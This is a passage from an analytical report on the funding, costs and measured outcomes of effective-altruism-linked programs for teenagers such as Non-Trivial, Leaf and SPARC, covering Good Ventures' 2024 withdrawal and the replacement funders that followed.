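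Non-Trivial's participants are between 14 and 20 and carry out a research project of their choice, with mentors and scholarships. In its review of 2024, Non-Trivial counted more than 35,000 applications in two years. In 2023, 161 fellows completed the program. In 2024, 132 did, along with 420 "finalists" on a separate program. Former participants had helped write reports for the UN and had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

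When asked how likely they were to recommend the program, the 2024 fellows gave an average of 9.0 out of 10, up from 8.5 the year before. They gave 9.2 when asked whether it had helped them engage with the question of how to make a difference. These answers are evidence that students liked the program and felt it had done what it promised, but there was no comparison group, as with the scores from Leaf's courses.

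Non-Trivial also surveyed earlier fellows and the 2024 finalists about the program's impact, and 164 of the 454 people replied (36%). People who got a lot out of a program are probably more likely to answer questions about it, so the results may overstate its impact.

The fellows' academic figures are strong, but mainly because the program selects strong applicants, who would do well even if it taught them nothing. The 61 fellows from 2024 who gave a score on the SAT, the US college admissions test, averaged 1558, slightly above the Harvard average that Non-Trivial quoted. Among fellows who reported a university place, 67% of the 48 from 2023 were going to an Ivy League or world top-ten university, compared with 43% of the 37 from 2024. With so few people in each group, the fall may mean little.

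Non-Trivial acknowledged that two years was too soon to judge its impact, but it could still have learned something by comparing successful applicants with those who narrowly missed a place. Leaf had done this, and with 35,000 applications Non-Trivial could have done it on a much larger scale.

It estimated that taking 100 more Non-Trivial fellows would cost about $360,000, or $3,600 each. That is far less than the cost of a place at Atlas and about eleven times Harris's figure of £250 per Fellow for Leaf's early 2024 courses. But Leaf's Fellows mostly joined discussion groups, while Non-Trivial's received scholarships and mentoring for their own research. There is no way to tell which was better value without evidence of what either group did later.

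### What the published reasons leave out

Open Philanthropy explained its grants in less detail as they grew. Its explanation of the $304,000 grant for SPARC in 2016 included a budget, a reservation and plans for follow-up. It explained the $5 million grant for Atlas in three sentences and the first grant for Non-Trivial, of $1,005,000, in two. Nearly all the later explanations end with the statement that the grant "falls within our focus area" of building a community to reduce global catastrophic risks.

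That wording is partly a later edit, in line with Open Philanthropy's wider move away from the language of longtermism. Good Ventures describes the first Atlas grant as helping to grow the community of people working "to improve the long-run future", while the wording in Open Philanthropy's version is "to reduce global catastrophic risks". The reason for SPARC's 2022 grant also changed. In Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* (2022), the hope is that students will pursue ideas related to "effective altruism and longtermism", but the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* replaces longtermism with the reduction of catastrophic risks.

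Readers can't work out from the later explanations how many students Open Philanthropy expected a grant to reach or what it thought a place should cost. Explanations for renewals also omit what the previous grant had achieved. Atlas, ESPR and SPARC all brought teenagers together for a week or more, yet the published reasons never mention safeguarding. The investigators may well have considered all this in private. Non-Trivial's review quoted Open Philanthropy's lead grantmaker for the program, who referred to internal estimates that put it above the funder's cost-effectiveness bar for this kind of outreach. Those estimates are not public, so outsiders can't check them or compare them with estimates for Atlas or ESPR.

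Leaf's known grants from the EA Infrastructure Fund total about $402,000, less than 5% of what Atlas received from Open Philanthropy alone. Leaf's largest grant was slightly smaller than what Open Philanthropy gave the Apollo debate camp.

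## The end of the funding and what replaced it

On June 14, 2024, four months after Open Philanthropy's last ordinary grant to FABRIC, Good Ventures, which funded all these grants, announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes". Together, these made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It would also stop entering new causes by default. It had already told the affected grantees, and it apologized to them.

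Five percent of what Good Ventures gave through Open Philanthropy in 2023 is just under $29 million. Programs for teenagers fit easily within that amount, since the known grants to Atlas and Non-Trivial that year came to about $3.6 million.

Good Ventures explained that rapid expansion had overstretched its leaders because each new cause took up their time. They wanted fewer strategies, ones they felt "more bought in" on. The leaders, not Open Philanthropy's staff, made the decision, and they thought it very likely that they were giving up significant opportunities to do good.

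### How the exit from high school programs became known

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of what it was dropping, as Tremlett (2024) pointed out five months later in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift*. People in the movement pieced together partial lists, which included wild animals, invertebrates, the moral status of digital minds, human genetic engineering and the rationality community, but not high school programs.

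In its review of 2024, the grantee Non-Trivial attributed an unexpected funding gap to "Good Ventures' exit from high school programs". It was short of about $360,000 for 2025 and $1 million for 2026.

Open Philanthropy's grant pages support this account. It made three exit grants, final payments that give an organization time to find other funders, worth about $1.68 million together:

- SPARC received $180,000 in August 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support*. That is more than a year's costs at the camp's present size.
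- FABRIC received $582,000 in November 2024, which Open Philanthropy expected to last about a year. The previous grant had been worth $718,000 a year.
- Non-Trivial received $916,374 over two years in April 2025, according to Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial — Exit Grant*. At about $458,000 a year, this was less than half of what Non-Trivial had said it needed for 2026.

SPARC and ESPR may also have lost their funding because Good Ventures was withdrawing from the rationality community, to which both camps have close ties. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, named both among the groups affected by that withdrawal. Their exit grants alone would therefore not show that the students' age mattered. Non-Trivial is better evidence that it did, since rationality is not its focus.

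When Open Philanthropy handed its funding program for university groups back to the Centre for Effective Altruism, it said that Good Ventures was not exiting that area. Good Ventures was therefore still willing to fund efforts to introduce young people to effective altruism, at least once they had reached university.

### The dispute over the reasons

In the public discussion after the announcement, Dustin Moskovitz explained the decision more fully. He said that money had come to feel almost unlimited, and that he had wrongly assumed the same of the other things a funder needs, such as attention, energy and political influence. He also cited the stress. He felt responsible for whatever his money paid for, and he had disagreed with the results too often to trust Open Philanthropy's judgment by default.

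He had first tried to deal with the problem one grant at a time, but he could not tell in advance which grants he would later regret. He therefore cut whole categories where his conviction was low and the potential for trouble was high. He objected when people reduced this to a fear of bad publicity.

Someone suggested that Moskovitz endow an independent grantmaker and leave the decisions to it. He had once proposed this himself, but Open Philanthropy's staff had persuaded him that the public would still hold him responsible. By the same reasoning, the public would hold him responsible for Good Ventures' money that reached projects like Leaf through the EA Infrastructure Fund.

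Habryka thought the policy was closer to a blacklist than to a shorter list of priorities. He said an organization that did good work on AI safety could lose all its funding because of its other activities or the community it belonged to, and that several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed this. He argued that a funder should judge groups by their effect on the problem, and that excluding unpopular ideas would drive away the people most willing to follow an argument to an awkward conclusion. Habryka was not neutral, since Lightcone had lost funding itself, but Moskovitz accepted that his own approach had been broad.

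Habryka and Moskovitz agreed that the movement relied too heavily on one donor. Habryka said Open Philanthropy had discouraged his attempts to bring in other donors, and Moskovitz accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time lost. Alexander Berger, who led Open Philanthropy, also called the reliance a structural risk. He conceded that staff could no longer make a "non-trivial" share of their most valuable grants, though he thought it was a matter of judgment whether the change was huge.

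Non-Trivial seems to have been one of those grants, since Open Philanthropy's estimates had put it above the bar. The funding therefore probably ended for some reason other than a staff judgment that Non-Trivial was failing. The staff and the donors were applying different tests. A grantmaker could think a program was worth its cost on average, and a donor who also counted his own attention and peace of mind could still decide against it.

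Neither Moskovitz nor Cari Tuna is known to have explained publicly why high school programs failed the donors' test. Slow results and the risk of a safeguarding failure may have counted against the programs, but this is a guess. The donors could equally have stopped funding them because they wanted fewer things to think about.

Good Ventures later relaxed the policy. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would again support work on digital minds, and would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy and a few smaller areas case by case. Open Philanthropy did not mention high school programs in the update, but said it expected to find money for the most promising projects, even those that did not suit Good Ventures, because it was working with more donors.

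According to CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice posted in March by a University of Washington research center, the renamed funder was open to programs for people "at any career stage". It is unclear whether that included school pupils, whereas the 2021 call had invited programs for people as young as 15.

### Carina Initiatives and the other new funders

The EA Infrastructure Fund provided the first replacement funding. It gave Non-Trivial $394,000 in October 2024 to take another 100 students, each with a $2,000 scholarship, according to Longterm Wiki's *Funding for online programs helping an additional 100 gifted high-schoolers*. Some of this money may also have come from Good Ventures.

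The main replacement was Carina Initiatives, a US philanthropic fund that finds and develops mathematical talent. It aims to send more children, from more communities, "to the frontiers of science and technology". It is one of two lead funders of a $16.5 million commitment to National Math Stars. That program supports gifted children from as early as third grade until they finish high school and invests more than $100,000 in each.

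Carina Initiatives' stated motive differs from Open Philanthropy's. Carina believes that AI is about to bring a technological revolution, but it emphasizes that education usually lags behind such changes by generations. A funder with that view can value a course for able teenagers even if none of them ever works on catastrophic risks. There is no sign so far that the change of funder has altered what Leaf teaches, and in early 2026 Leaf was still running its courses on moral mathematics, biology, AI and history.

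Carina first agreed to pay for Leaf's courses through summer 2026, as Leaf reported after its summer 2025 cohort. Carina has since become the "multi-year anchor funder" of both Leaf and Non-Trivial. ESPR's *FAQ* says that Carina also funds FABRIC and that a Carina grant keeps the camps free. The size of these grants is not public.

Leaf, Non-Trivial and FABRIC now depend on one foundation, Carina, rather than the diverse funders Berger and Moskovitz had hoped for. Granted AI, a site that compiles foundation records, puts Carina's giving at $7.6 million in 2023, a little over 1% of what Good Ventures gave through Open Philanthropy that year. If Carina's priorities changed, all three programs could lose their main funder at once.

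FABRIC has continued on a slightly smaller scale, listing four camps for 2024, three for 2025 and two for 2026. The two for 2026 are ESPR and the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR), which takes students aged 16 to 21. One of the two camps missing from the 2026 list is a joint venture with SPARC that alternates between Europe and the US, so its absence may mean little. The other is a spring camp in Taiwan that ran in 2024 and 2025. FABRIC has not said whether money was the reason.

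SPARC found new backers in quantitative trading firms, which recruit many people with the skills its students have. In an appeal on Manifund, SPARC reported $120,000 from these firms. The camp costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year for about 30 students, so this money can cover most or all of it. That cost is less than half the $350,000 a year that Open Philanthropy granted in 2022. SPARC would rather not have the firms as its only sponsors, and was asking for money to support students' own projects during and after the camp. The 2026 camp was due to run from July 22 to August 1 in California, according to Borderless' *SPARC*, a program listing.

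### Leaf's tuition and its merger with Non-Trivial

Leaf warned in 2024 that it might have to close. It now charges parents tuition instead of asking them for donations. For the winter 2026 cohort it introduced four tuition tiers, from free to a "supporter" rate, and gave free places to everyone who asked. Revenue doubled, according to Leaf, while the share of students who paid nothing rose by 15 percentage points to 42%.

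The cohort brought in about $45,000. About 213 of the 368 students paid, an average of a little over $200 per paying family. Leaf had also opened its courses to students outside the UK for the first time, accepting people from more than 30 countries. That made scheduling harder, and the share of accepted students who enrolled fell from 92% to 84%.

Leaf registered as a US charity, Leaf Inc., in 2025. By the autumn of 2026 Non-Trivial, the larger and more expensive of the two organizations and the one that Open Philanthropy had funded, had moved under the same legal entity. The two still run separate programs. Jonah Boucher leads both full-time, and the advisers include Jamie Harris and Peter McIntyre.

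The merger complicates the question of whether Open Philanthropy ever funded Leaf. Open Philanthropy's exit grant to Non-Trivial was meant to last two years from about April 2025, so some of it may have been unspent when Non-Trivial joined Leaf Inc. Any remaining money would have supported Non-Trivial's program inside Leaf's legal entity. It would not count as a grant to Leaf, because Open Philanthropy awarded it to Non-Trivial for its own fellowship before the merger.

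Leaf also referred 43 graduates of its winter cohort to Non-Trivial's spring program. Twenty had not applied there on their own, and Non-Trivial had initially rejected the other 23 but accepted them after they did well at Leaf.

### Costs and results in 2026

Non-Trivial and Leaf published joint results for the year so far. Leaf's costs in the table are its tuition revenue minus its reported surplus.

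| Program | Applicants | Completions | Approximate cost | Cost per completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf, winter | 3,901 | 320 | $35,000 | $109 |
| Leaf, summer | 3,580 | 364 | $41,000 | $113 |
| Non-Trivial, Research Foundations and Fellowship | 3,823 for Research Foundations | 542 | $300,000 | $554 |

Leaf's figures cover only the costs of running each cohort, not curriculum development, training, insurance, legal fees or other general costs. Tuition produced a surplus of about $28,000 over the two cohorts, which would probably not pay one full-time salary, so Leaf still needs Carina. Every $50,000 of general costs would add about $73 to the cost of each of the year's 684 certificates.

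Non-Trivial did not say how much of its $300,000 was overhead. Its average also combines two very different programs. Of the 542 completions, 417 were in Research Foundations, which ran from February to March, and 125 were in the summer Fellowship. A student who finished both would count twice. Non-Trivial also awarded $63,000 in project grants and scholarships to Fellows.

Leaf is still very likely cheaper per completion than Non-Trivial, since its general costs would have to reach about $300,000 a year for the averages to match. However, completing Leaf means earning a certificate from a five-week course, while completing Non-Trivial means finishing a research project.

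Leaf has also become cheaper. A certificate now costs about a third of Harris's figure for a completed Fellow in early 2024, though Leaf has since changed its student categories and may not be giving each student the same support as before.

Leaf was especially proud that 87% of its winter students earned certificates, up from 68% in the previous cohort, and credited clearer communication and smoother operations. The summer rate was 76%, but completion probably did not fall. The winter figure is a share of the students who enrolled, while the summer figure closely matches the share of everyone accepted. Measured against acceptances, the rates were about 73% in winter and 75% in summer.

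Students' average ratings of how likely they were to recommend the programs ranged from 8.6 to 9.2 out of 10, much as in earlier years. When asked whether their career plans had changed, Leaf's winter students gave an average answer of 5.1 on a ten-point scale, up from 4.7. Over four-fifths said they had changed their views on which global problems were most pressing. As before, there was no comparison group.

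Non-Trivial also reported that no feedback form from Research Foundations, anonymous or otherwise, had mentioned harm from the content, the ideology or other people. That is more than most such programs publish, but it is better evidence about open mistreatment than about undue influence, which a 17-year-old may recognize only years later.

Both programs have become a recruiting channel for the wider movement. Their application forms offer newsletters from groups such as 80,000 Hours and produced over 15,000 subscriptions for six organizations in 2026. Leaf estimated that the roughly 7,000 subscriptions from its winter round were worth between $32,000 and $75,000 to the organizations, about as much as parents paid in tuition. Most of the teenagers who apply never get a place, so the newsletters may be the programs' only continuing contact with them.

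Some early evidence about careers comes from Non-Trivial and Leaf, which have traced what more than 500 alumni went on to do. They found over 40 who had been staff, fellows or organizers at effective altruist or AI safety organizations, including people at the AI safety group Redwood Research and organizers of student groups at Oxford and Berkeley. That is about 8% of those traced, but alumni with a public role are easier to trace. Leaf alone had more than 3,000 course alumni on its mailing list in 2025, and 40 people would be little more than 1% of them. The true share probably lies between the two, and many alumni are still too young to have started a career.
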